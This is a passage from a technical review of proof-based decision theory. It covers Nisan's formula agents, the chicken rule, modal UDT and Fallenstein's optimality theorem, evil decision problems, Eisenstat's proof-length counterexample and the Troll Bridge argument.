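The new version excludes a spurious statement that PA proves by first refuting the action, because that proof would have to be longer than the refutation, but it doesn't exclude one that has another short proof. The author suggested searching further, for instance by 100 more units of length, but an agent that has found a spurious statement doesn't know how much longer the genuine proof is. The refutation that would expose the conflict may be much too long for any margin chosen in advance. Ruling that out still requires Nesov's L.

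Nesov also wanted to apply the method to other players. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a weak predictor plays Newcomb's problem against an agent powerful enough to simulate it. The agent treats the simulated prediction as settled and takes both boxes, so the predictor has to predict that it will. Nesov suggested a predictor that tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it fails. The agent takes both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor has predicted one box. Taking both boxes would make that prediction false, so a sound agent finds no such proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove what the predictor does on the assumption that the agent takes one box. Nesov proposed that controlling an event means being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own action.

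Slepnev and Wei Dai doubted the plan could work, since the agent could prove what the predictor does by simulating it. Nesov replied that M is small compared with the agent's capacity, and that the agent decides before it gets far enough to simulate the predictor. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov had no algorithm for that, and he listed as an open problem the proof that both players end up with one box.

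### An agent that is a formula

The oracle is dispensable in another way if the agent needn't be a program at all. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, used the diagonal lemma to define an agent as a formula that mentions its own provable properties. The agent has two actions, C and D, and the formula assigns one by these rules:

1. If PA proves that the action isn't D, it is D.
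2. Otherwise, if PA proves that the action isn't C, it is C.
3. Otherwise, if there are numbers a and b, with a larger than b, for which PA proves that C brings a and D brings b, it is C.
4. Otherwise it is D.

No algorithm computes this agent's action, but the action is well defined, and one can write out every proof in full. Nisan showed that in a simple choice where C gives a and D gives b, the agent takes C exactly when a is larger than b, assuming that PA is consistent and doesn't prove its own inconsistency.

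In the prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation (C) be worth 1 to each player, mutual defection (D) 0, exploiting the other player 2, and being exploited −1. Both players use the formula, but with different index numbers, so PA has to prove that they act alike. It can do so by cases. If PA is inconsistent, rule 1 gives D for both. If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, then it also proves that rule 1 applies and the action is D, so rule 2 gives C for both. In the remaining case, rules 1 and 2 don't apply. If one player cooperates, it must be by rule 3, which with these payoffs requires a proof that C yields 1 and D yields 0. Such a proof also proves that the two moves match, so rule 3 applies to the other player as well. The moves therefore match in every case, and PA proves this, so rule 3 makes both players cooperate.

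Rule 4 favours D, so it isn't obvious that the agent would do equally well if the letters were swapped. Nisan first conjectured that it would, and later posted a proof in the comments.

### The order of the checks

PA's proof that Nisan's players match depended on both making the same move if PA were inconsistent. Slepnev's post doesn't specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions, and in March 2013 a LessWrong contributor showed that the order matters.

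Two of Slepnev's agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting the other player is worth 5 and being exploited is worth 0. They differ only in that Agent 1 first checks whether PA proves it won't defect, while Agent 2 first checks whether PA proves it won't cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so each agent would take the action it checks first. Agent 1 would defect and get 5, and Agent 2 would cooperate and get 0. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, so whatever it proves must hold in that case too. Therefore, the only utility it could prove for Agent 1 defecting is 5, and the only one it could prove for Agent 2 cooperating is 0.

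Agent 2 won't cooperate if that gives it 0, the worst payoff in the game, so Agent 1 can't get 5. If PA proved a utility for each of Agent 1's actions, Agent 1 would defect, falsely expecting 5. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove a utility for both, and Agent 1 breaks down. Two agents with the same list would have cooperated. The same problem arises in other games, because for the action that any such agent checks first, PA can prove at most the utility that would result if PA were inconsistent.

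Slepnev replied that he had only claimed a result for identical agents. He asked whether you should cooperate with a version of yourself that has an innocent-looking change, even though you can't prove that it won't exploit you. He saw UDT as a theory for a single player that looks for perfect copies of itself, and thought that games between different agents probably needed a big new insight. That is a fair defence of what the post claimed, but the example shows that a very small difference between the players is enough to break the result. In a sound theory, the two programs would behave identically in every case that actually arises, except for what they can prove about each other.

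One suggestion was to go through PA's theorems in order and act on the first one that refutes an action, instead of checking the actions one by one. The same problem returns if two agents list the theorems in different orders, unless PA can prove that the first refutations they find would lead to the same action.

Another alternative, described in the January 2012 post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, avoids the rule. Its agent searches for proofs for a fixed time, then takes the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility, like the variant mentioned under the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent eventually proves that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000, and it can get that much only by taking one box.

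The fixed time is again an arbitrary constant. Someone proposed removing it by using a stronger oracle that considers all the lower bounds at once, and having the agent return an error if there is no highest one. This fails when utilities have no upper limit. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take any of the actions, so it proves every lower bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, and the agent returns an error. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does.

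### Can an agent do without the rule?

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out how a class of agents behaves without the chicken rule. Each agent has a finite, numbered list of actions and a provability oracle. For each action, it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order, provable in PA, and keeps the first one for which PA proves the consequence statement. It then takes the action with the highest kept utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. The analysis assumes that utility depends only on the action taken and that PA proves the true consequence statement for each action.

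Predicting such an agent requires only two numbers for each action, its true utility and the first utility the agent tries for it. Suppose PA proves a false utility that the agent tries before the true one. PA then proves two different utilities for the same action, so it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. From this, PA proves every utility for the action, including the first one the agent tries. So the agent always keeps either the first utility or the true one.

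With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when its true utility and the first utility tried for it both beat the first utility tried for the better action, with ties settled by the tie rule. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA refuted the ten, the agent would keep these values and take the five. By Löb's theorem, PA does refute the ten, and the agent takes the five. If the agent instead tries 0 first for both bills, it takes whichever bill the tie rule favors. For longer lists of actions, Benson-Tilsen shows that the same kind of comparison, made in one pass through the list, always leaves a single winner, and that the agent takes this action.

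A search order is always safe if the agent first tries, for every action, a utility at least as high as that of any possible outcome (or a formal symbol that counts as higher than every number). The agent then gets the best available result, by the argument that Soares and Fallenstein borrowed for their own procedure, which also starts from the best outcome. This search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that nothing else guarantees the best result for agents of this class if one doesn't know the true utilities in advance.

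The conclusion is slightly too strong, because its proof assumes that some possible utility is higher than the other action's utility. If 5 and 10 are the only possible utilities, an agent that tries 10 first for one action and 5 first for the other, and breaks ties in favor of the latter, also always does as well as it can. This exception hardly matters when there are many possible utilities. The restriction to agents that follow this search procedure matters more, since modal UDT later worked without a separate chicken rule.

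Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule.

The rule doesn't prevent anyone from learning the agent's action by means other than proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it, so a brain scan can reveal that it will take the five. PA alone still doesn't prove A=5. But if the agent's theory included the scan's result as an axiom, the theory would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, step 1 would make the agent take it, and the axiom would be false. An agent with the chicken rule therefore can't add a correct forecast of its own choice to the theory it consults, however good the evidence for that forecast.

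## Modal UDT: what it can be proved to achieve and where it fails

Nisan's agent showed that a decision procedure can be a formula instead of a program. If the formula contains only □, propositional connectives, and letters for actions and outcomes, provability logic applies to it directly and can be used to calculate what the agent does. Slepnev put updateless decision theory into this form, now called modal UDT, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* in November 2014. (The AI Alignment Forum lists the post under 2017 and his username, cousin_it.) The framework comes from the "modal agents" that Barasz and colleagues designed to play the prisoner's dilemma. Benja Fallenstein proved most of the main results about modal UDT.

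### Decision theories and decision problems as formulas

Suppose there are finitely many actions and finitely many outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Treat each sentence "A=a" and each sentence "U=u" as a letter of provability logic. In a comment under cousin_it's post, Fallenstein defined two kinds of object:

- A decision theory has one formula for each action, which gives the condition for taking that action. The letters for actions and outcomes may occur only inside boxes.
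- A decision problem has one formula for each outcome, which gives the condition for that outcome. The letters for actions may occur anywhere.

In later versions, GL must also prove that exactly one action and exactly one outcome occur. The rule about boxes reflects a difference between the two programs. The world's program can run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the world, because if it also ran the world, the two would call each other forever.

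To find out what a decision theory does on a problem, we replace each outcome letter in the theory with the problem's formula for that outcome. This gives one equation for each action, in which the action letters occur only inside boxes. By the fixed-point theorem, the equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The solution gives the agent's action, and the problem's formulas then give the outcome.

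Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* connects this to programs. It represents the agent as a program with a provability oracle, derives from the source code an equation that PA proves about the program's output, and solves the same equation in GL. Since solutions are unique, the solution also describes the program.

### A yes-or-no choice

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, starts with the question "Would you like some chocolate?" Let Y be the sentence that the agent says yes, and C the sentence that it gets chocolate. The simplest rule is

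Y ↔ □(Y → C)

The agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no.

If the agent gets chocolate exactly when it says yes, then C is equivalent to Y. The box then contains the tautology Y → Y, so Y is true and the agent gets its chocolate.

If the chocolate instead goes to people who say no, then C is equivalent to ¬Y. The box contains Y → ¬Y, which is equivalent to ¬Y, so the equation becomes Y ↔ □¬Y. Its solution, derived in the Background section, is □⊥. Since PA is consistent, Y is false. The agent says no and again gets chocolate.

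This rule never looks for a reason to say no. The full procedure of modal UDT collects every provable sentence of the form "this action implies this outcome" and takes the action that goes with the best outcome on the list. A fixed order settles ties, and if the list is empty, the agent takes a default action. In the chocolate problem there are four sentences to check, and the procedure comes down to a single formula:

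Y ↔ □(Y → C) ∨ [□(Y → ¬C) ∧ ¬□(¬Y → C)]

So the agent says "yes" if and only if either "yes" provably leads to chocolate, or "yes" provably leads to no chocolate and PA doesn't prove that "no" leads to chocolate. When C is Y, the first box again contains a tautology. When C is ¬Y, the sentence ¬Y → C is a tautology, so the second case is impossible and the definition reduces to Y ↔ □¬Y. The answers are the same as before.

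### Choosing a whole policy

One can also go through the outcomes from best to worst and take the first action that provably leads to the current outcome. This is equivalent to collecting the whole list, and it makes modal UDT the formula-based counterpart of the procedure Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015.

With more letters, the procedure can choose policies. In Wei Dai's coordination game, let L1 mean that copy 1 goes Left and L2 that copy 2 goes Left. The copies earn 20 dollars if exactly one of these sentences is true. Suppose the agent checks the policy "both Left" first. If PA proved that this policy earns 20 dollars, the agent would adopt it and earn nothing, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore moves on to the next policy, "copy 1 Left, copy 2 Right", which provably earns the money. Both copies run the same search, so they adopt the same policy.

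Slepnev's slides treat chance in a similar way. To get home, a driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but can't remember at either one whether it is the first or the second. At each intersection the driver sees a coin flip. The agent's two letters are "continue on heads" and "continue on tails". There are four outcome letters, one for each pair of flips, and the agent prefers outcomes in which the driver gets home for more of the four pairs. A driver who ignores the coin never gets home. One who continues on heads and exits on tails gets home when the flips are heads and then tails, which happens a quarter of the time. The reverse policy does equally well and no policy does better. Modal UDT picks one of these two.

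### Spurious implications that do no harm

Slepnev's post originally claimed that spurious implications would be unprovable. Fallenstein found a counterexample in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent checks the ten before the five. PA proves A=10 → U=10 from the world's program, so the agent takes the ten. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA also proves A≠5, and therefore A=5 → U=10. The agent's list contains both this spurious implication and the genuine A=5 → U=5. The agent still takes the ten because it checks that action first.

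Suppose the agent checks the five first instead. Since U is 10 only if A is 10, the sentence A=5 → U=10 is equivalent to A≠5. The agent takes the five exactly when PA proves this sentence, so A=5 ↔ □(A≠5). This is the chocolate equation again, so A=5 is equivalent to □⊥, and the agent takes the ten. PA can't prove that the agent takes the ten, so this time the list contains no spurious implication.

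Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious implications. This is because if PA refutes an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent then gets that outcome. Benson-Tilsen gave the same argument for searches that start from the best outcome.

This is also why modal UDT doesn't need the chicken rule. Fallenstein pointed out in the discussion that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility for each action, whereas modal UDT checks every pair of action and outcome. An action that the agent provably won't take therefore looks like a way to get the best outcome, so the agent favors it, much as the chicken rule would require. Abram Demski called this an implicit chicken rule. PA can never prove what an agent with the explicit rule will do, but it can sometimes prove what modal UDT will do, though only if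 the agent gets the best outcome.

### Calculating the action

The procedure consults an oracle about proofs of any length, but an ordinary computer can work out what the agent does by finding which statements are true in each world of the chain, starting from the bottom. *A primer on provability logic* mentions a program that did this for the agents of Barasz and colleagues, and in February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended it to modal UDT.

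In one problem with a good and a bad outcome, action 1 brings the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 brings it if PA is inconsistent. The agent might check four implications in this order: action 1 leads to good, action 2 leads to good, action 1 leads to bad, action 2 leads to bad. At each world, it acts on the first implication that is true at every lower world.

| World | Action | Outcome |
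|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | bad |
| 1 | 2 | bad |
| 2 | 1 | good |
| 3 and above | 2 | bad |

At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the agent acts on the first implication and takes action 1. Since □⊥ is one of those sentences, action 1 brings the bad outcome, and the first implication is false at world 0. At world 1 the agent moves on to the second implication, which is false there. At world 2 it moves on to the third, which is false there too. The fourth implication is true at every world.

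The agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome, even though PA is consistent and action 1 would have brought the good one. It does this because PA can prove that action 2 leads to the bad outcome but can't prove any consequence of action 1. Giving the agent more axioms fixes the problem.

### The optimality theorem

Any theorem about how well an agent does has to exclude worlds that reward or punish the agent for how it reasons. Fallenstein called a problem extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves this, which is the formal definition of a fair problem. A problem is provably extensional if the letters for the agent's actions occur only outside boxes, as in the problem about PA's consistency.

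Two agents can take the same action and still get different outcomes if the outcome depends on whether the action is provable (that is, if A=1 appears inside a box). Suppose one agent's sentence A=1 is ⊤ and another's is ¬□⊥. Both sentences are true, so both agents take action 1. But PA proves only the first, so if an agent gets the better outcome only when PA proves A=1, the first agent gets it and the second does not.

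Fallenstein's theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem when it searches for proofs in PA+φ. PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. It proves S exactly when PA proves φ → S, so GL can also express proofs in PA+φ. The proof of the theorem has four steps.

1. For each action a, let f(a) be the outcome for an agent that always takes a. Let φ be the sentence that lists all these outcomes. It is true by construction.
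2. For each action a, PA+φ proves A=a → U=f(a). If A=a, the agent does what the constant agent does, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ specifies which one that is.
3. Let b be an action for which f(b) is as good as possible. The agent's search, which starts with the best outcomes, stops at A=b → U=f(b) at the latest.
4. Wherever the search stops, the agent takes the action in question. PA+φ is sound, so the agent gets the outcome it has proved, which is at least as good as f(b). No agent can do better than f(b).

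Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Suppose PA+φ is sound and proves which action a rival decision theory takes on a fair problem and which outcome it gets. Then modal UDT with PA+φ does at least as well as the rival. The argument is nearly the same. If the rival takes action a and gets outcome u, then by extensionality PA+φ proves that modal UDT would also get u by taking a. The search stops at that implication or at one with an outcome at least as good.

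### One kind of axiom for every problem

In both versions φ is tailored to the problem. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a simplification that removes the tailoring. An axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ preceded by n boxes, suffices for any fair modal problem if n is large enough.

This follows from the chain of worlds, where ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at worlds n and above. A letterless sentence S with k boxes keeps the same value from world k upwards. If S is true of arithmetic and n is at least k, then ¬□ⁿ⊥ → S is true at every world, so PA proves it, and PA+¬□ⁿ⊥ proves S. The sentence φ in Fallenstein's proof is letterless because it mentions only the constant agents, so PA+¬□ⁿ⊥ proves φ once n reaches the number of boxes in φ.

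For n=1 the axiom states that PA is consistent, for n=2 that PA is still consistent with the first axiom added, and so on. The n=1 axiom is enough for the problem about PA's consistency, because with it PA proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so the agent takes action 1.

The comment adds that the result also holds for the version of modal UDT that has an explicit chicken rule.

### Problems built to defeat a given theory

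The theorem allows a different n for each problem, and no single n works for all of them. The LessWrong user drnickbone had already argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. Fallenstein expressed the argument in modal formulas in a post dated January 2015.

For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem in which an agent's outcome depends on what T would do on that same problem. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that T's action there is well defined. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as T, and the best outcome otherwise. The problem is provably extensional because the actual agent's action appears only outside boxes. T itself therefore gets the second-best outcome, while some agent that always takes one fixed action gets the best.

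Modal UDT with plain PA and two actions gets the second-best outcome on its own evil problem, whatever it does. The sentence "action 1 leads to the best outcome" is therefore equivalent to "the agent doesn't take action 1", and likewise for action 2. If the agent checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 at every world from 2 upwards. So it actually takes action 1, and an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

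Modal UDT with the extra axiom ¬□□⊥ also gets the best outcome on this problem. The axiom is true exactly at worlds 2 and above, where the weaker agent always takes action 1. The stronger agent can therefore prove that the weaker agent takes action 1, so it takes action 2 itself. However, there is also an evil problem for the stronger agent.

Some participants in the discussion thought this family of problems was less damaging than it looks. One argued that the competitor wins only because it thinks for longer or knows something that UDT doesn't. If someone told UDT what the competitor does, UDT could do equally well. Christiano's version of the optimality theorem makes this precise for fair problems. Another suggestion was that a randomizing agent could avoid the problem if the world can't observe its coin flips, but drnickbone's original post had already covered this case. With N actions,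 the problem can reward whichever action the theory is least likely to take, which has a probability of at most 1/N.

### Worlds that look for proofs about the agent

The optimality theorem doesn't cover problems in which the agent's action occurs inside a box. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found that here the trouble goes beyond choosing the right n. Consider two problems:

- In problem X, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves A=1.
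- In problem Y, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves A=2.

An agent that always takes action 1 succeeds in X, and one that always takes action 2 succeeds in Y. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory succeeds in both. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true. The letters in a decision theory occur only inside boxes, so its formulas pick the same action at world 0 in every problem. To succeed in X, the theory would have to take action 1 at every world, including world 0, but to succeed in Y it would have to take action 2 at world 0.

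If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the decision theory would take the same action in X and Y. So if PA proved that the theory takes different actions in X and Y, it would prove its own consistency.

Modal UDT with action 1 first in its order succeeds in X and fails in Y, and its behaviour in Y is curious.

| World | Action in Y | PA proves A=2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | good |
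| 1 | 1 | false | bad |
| 2 and above | 2 | false | bad |

The agent really does take action 2 in Y, as it should. It goes unrewarded because PA can't prove that it takes action 2.

Newcomb's problem runs into the same difficulty if the predictor puts the million in the box only when PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. Fallenstein and Soares used their program to show that modal UDT then takes its default action, whatever that is. Calculating the chain by hand gives the same result if the agent checks taking one box before taking both. PA proves no consequence for either action, so the agent takes its default. PA also doesn't prove that the agent takes one box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. An agent whose default is to take both boxes gets 1,000 dollars, and one whose default is to take one box gets nothing. An agent that always takes one box, without proving anything,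 gets the million.

### The strange worlds behind an action not taken

Fallenstein traced another failure to the possible worlds in which the agent examines an action it won't take. A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The natural numbers are one model. Nonstandard models also have elements that come after all the natural numbers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. So when PA proves A=a → U=u, the outcome is u in every model where the agent takes action a. Fallenstein suggested treating these models as the possible worlds in which the agent examines a. If the agent doesn't take a, all of them are nonstandard.

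Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule, and let a be an action it doesn't actually take. In general, the agent takes a only in models of PA where □(A≠a) is true. Such a model has an element that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of A≠a", but this element is not an ordinary number and codes no real proof. The chicken rule then makes the agent take a in that model. So the agent evaluates a by looking only at worlds in which PA "proves" that it won't take a. Modal UDT does something very similar through its search order.

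This is odd but usually harmless, because in most worlds the outcome depends on the agent's action and not on what PA proves about it. Fallenstein constructed a version of the five-and-ten problem where it matters. Action 2 always brings a middling outcome. Action 1 brings the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and the best outcome otherwise. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that does take action 1. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, including one that always takes it without any reasoning.

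Modal UDT takes action 2. With action 1 first in its order, the chain looks like this:

| World | Action | PA proves A≠1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | worst |
| 1 and above | 2 | false | middling |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where every boxed sentence is true, including □(A≠1), so it gets the worst outcome there. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent reasonably settles for the middle outcome.

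A stronger theory repairs this particular case. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+¬□⊥, it ignores what happens at world 0, takes action 1 everywhere, and gets the best outcome. But the same construction defeats the stronger agent if the problem depends on what PA+¬□⊥ proves instead of what PA proves.

Fallenstein took this failure more seriously than the evil problems. On its own evil problem, modal UDT does worse than some other agent, but it couldn't have done better by acting differently, since the problem would still have compared it with itself. In the variant of the five-and-ten problem, though, it seems the agent should have taken action 1. The agent also has no sign that its information is bad, because PA refutes neither action and proves exactly one outcome for each. In the problem about PA's consistency, the agent could at least have noticed that it had no proof about action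 1.

### What a fair problem is, and what the theorem assumes

cousin_it's post suggested that a problem is fair if every action implies some outcome and the agent can prove these implications. It then observed that modal UDT "obviously" gives the right answer on exactly this class of problems. That is correct, but it makes the result close to a definition, because a problem then counts as fair only if the agent knows enough to solve it.

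Fallenstein's definition is better in this respect, since a problem can be extensional whether or not any agent understands it. But it excludes some problems that look fair. In Slepnev's slides, Newcomb's problem has a prediction P that satisfies P ↔ A, where A means that the agent takes one box. That version is extensional, and so is one with a separately written predictor, such as agent2(), if PA proves that agent2() returns whatever the agent returns. If the prediction instead satisfies P ↔ □A, the problem is not extensional and the theorem doesn't apply, even though a predictor that proves things may seem as fair as one that runs a copy of the agent. LaVictoire described the problems that the theorem does cover as "truly one-player".

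The first version of the theorem also seems to assume much of what it should show, because φ lists the outcome of each action, and choosing the best action from such a list shouldn't be hard. If the agent may depend on the problem, there is a much simpler theorem that on every fair problem, some agent that always takes one fixed action also gets the best outcome.

Even so, Fallenstein's theorem shows that on fair problems modal UDT avoids a weakness that other proof-based agents can have. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent can prove what each bill is worth and still takes the five, so correct information about the outcomes isn't enough to make a proof-based agent choose well.

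The version with ¬□ⁿ⊥ achieves more. Its axioms don't mention the problem, and if some n is large enough for a problem, every larger n is too. So for any finite list of fair problems with the same numbers of actions and outcomes, there is a single n for which modal UDT does as well as possible on all of them. No constant agent can do that if two problems on the list require different actions.

Someone still has to choose n. A participant in a related discussion suggested an agent that starts with PA and moves to stronger theories, up to some limit, whenever it can't prove a definite outcome for an action. Such an agent might not need advice about most problems. But for any fixed limit, it would be a modal decision theory, so it would have an evil problem too.

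## Which provable conditionals describe real consequences

Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem shows that a consequence statement can misdescribe the consequences even when the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Identifying the theorems that describe real consequences therefore requires a test beyond provability, and an early candidate was proof length.

### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

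In Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's 2010 agent never finds the spurious theorem that taking both boxes brings 5,000,000 dollars, because its proof is far longer than the proof of the genuine theorem about the same action. At a workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured more generally that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ really would have held if φ had.

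The conjecture was deliberately informal. It relied on agreed examples of "legitimate" conditionals, such as "if one took both boxes, the million would be missing", and did not define the term. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false but had trouble finding a counterexample, and they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat then found one, which he set out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015). In slightly different notation, the world and the agent are:

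```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "A=1 → U=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to bring 10. But PA proves A=1 → U=0, by the following argument.

1. Suppose that A=1 and U is not 0. By the world's program, PA is consistent.
2. Since A=1, the agent's search succeeded, so □(A=1 → U=10).
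3. PA can check the proof that the search found, so it can also prove what the agent does. Hence □(A=1), and therefore □(U=10).
4. The world returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is inconsistent. This contradicts line 1.

PA proves A=1 → U=0 but not A=1 → U=10. If it proved both, the agent would take action 1, while the two conditionals together would refute A=1. The agent therefore takes action 2. Since only the first conditional is provable, the conjecture implies that action 1 would have led to U=0. The same argument gives A=1 → □⊥, so by the conjecture, taking action 1 would also have made arithmetic inconsistent.

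Because someone might object to comparing a proof with no proof at all, Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The argument above still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove A=1 → U=10, because a step-by-step trace of the agent's computation shows that it returns 2, which makes A=1 false. But any such proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

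Eisenstat traced the problem to line 2, which infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. The inference is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause, since the search causes the action. Pearl's causal models exclude such backward inferences by cutting an action's links to its causes. Eisenstat's example shows that proof length doesn't exclude them for logical facts.

### A second measure of length

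*Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* revises the conjecture. It adds two axioms to PA, a true one stating that PA is consistent (or something stronger) and a false one stating that the agent takes the action in question. The resulting theory may well be inconsistent and so prove every statement, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. If the shortest proof of S has length d and the shortest proof of ¬S has length e, then S gets the value e/(d+e). If d is 100 and e is 9,900, the value is 0.99.

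In Eisenstat's world, the axioms A=1 and "PA is consistent" give U=10 almost immediately. A proof of U=0 apparently has to go through the second incompleteness theorem first, so U=10 gets a value near 1, as it should.

The measure depends on what counts as a starting point, though. Mathematicians reuse theorems instead of proving them again each time, and a reader pointed out that the contradiction is much easier to reach if Gödel's theorem is already available. The measure also doesn't account for set theory before Russell's paradox, an example the post itself mentions. Mathematicians drew mostly sensible conclusions from its axioms, even though those axioms lead to a contradiction within a few lines.

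Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version of the revised conjecture, one that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. Let X be a statement of arithmetic that is unrelated to the decision and has no short proof or disproof. Action 1 brings 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action 2 brings 5. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a short proof in PA that action 1 brings 10, and otherwise takes action 2. No such proof exists, so it takes action 2.

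Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Its program implies that there is then a short proof that action 1 brings 10, and since PA is sound, action 1 does bring 10. This argument takes a few lines whether X is true or false. A comparably short proof of U=0 would presumably yield a short disproof of X, and no short disproof exists. So U=10 gets a high value even when X is false and action 1 would have brought 0.

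One commenter first accepted the verdict U=10, then recognised the backward step that had ruined the original conjecture, but kept the conjecture anyway because an agent needs some backward reasoning to learn from its own action what a closely related program will do. In Newcomb's problem, the useful inference goes from the agent's choice back to the computation that produced it, and from there to the prediction. Forbidding all such inferences makes the agent take both boxes, but allowing all of them makes it conclude that its choice determines whether PA is consistent.

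*Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements (explained in a later section). The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace probabilities with a more general kind of number. An algorithm could use those answers, but they would still need justification in cases where backward reasoning makes the shortest proof misleading.

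### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's idea is better known as the story Abram Demski told in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, wading across is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent.

Demski's agent compares all the consequence statements it can prove, but a simpler agent is enough to show what happens. The simpler agent crosses if PA proves that crossing brings 10, and otherwise it wades. Let C be the statement that this agent crosses.

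1. C ↔ □(C → U=10), by the agent's program.
2. C → □C, because C is equivalent to a boxed sentence.
3. If C and □(C → U=−10) both hold, then □¬C. By line 1, PA also proves C → U=10, and U can't be both numbers.
4. If C and □(C → U=−10) both hold, then □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(C → U=−10) → (C → U=−10), from line 4 and the troll's rule.
6. C → U=−10, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that crossing would be a disaster, and the agent wades. But PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe, and an agent that crossed without proving anything would get 10.

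Demski's write-up applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a reader objected that this isn't valid in general. One can't infer "if A, then B" from "if A, then □B → B". The derivation above avoids the problem because it applies the theorem to the whole conditional C → U=−10, with no assumption left open.

Another point in the discussion was that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski found it worrying in itself that whether an agent acts sensibly should depend on its default action. He also thought the argument could be restored by changing the troll to blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default too, although he hadn't checked the details.

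An agent that searches for proofs in the stronger theory PA+¬□⊥ proves that crossing the original bridge brings 10, so it crosses. This agrees with Fallenstein's optimality theorem, since the troll's rule mentions the agent's action only outside boxes. But a troll that checks the consistency of whatever theory the agent uses will stop this agent as well.

### Is the agent's reasoning a mistake?

Demski finds it reasonable for the proof-based agent to wade rather than cross the bridge, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also seems to think it can control whether PA is consistent.

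One reader thought the agent's reasoning looked sane in plain English. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. But proving that means I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously pathological. The reader also denied that the agent controls its own sanity, and compared it with an agent that jumps off a roof exactly when it can falsely prove that jumping is wise. Jumping would reveal a flaw in that agent's proofs without causing the flaw.

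This defence is right for someone watching the agent. The simple agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent, so anyone who knows its program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Another commenter suggested that the conditional is correct for an observer but wrong for the agent to use in deciding. Demski makes a related comparison with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own action as evidence about the world. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may still refuse to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA corresponds to the lesion.

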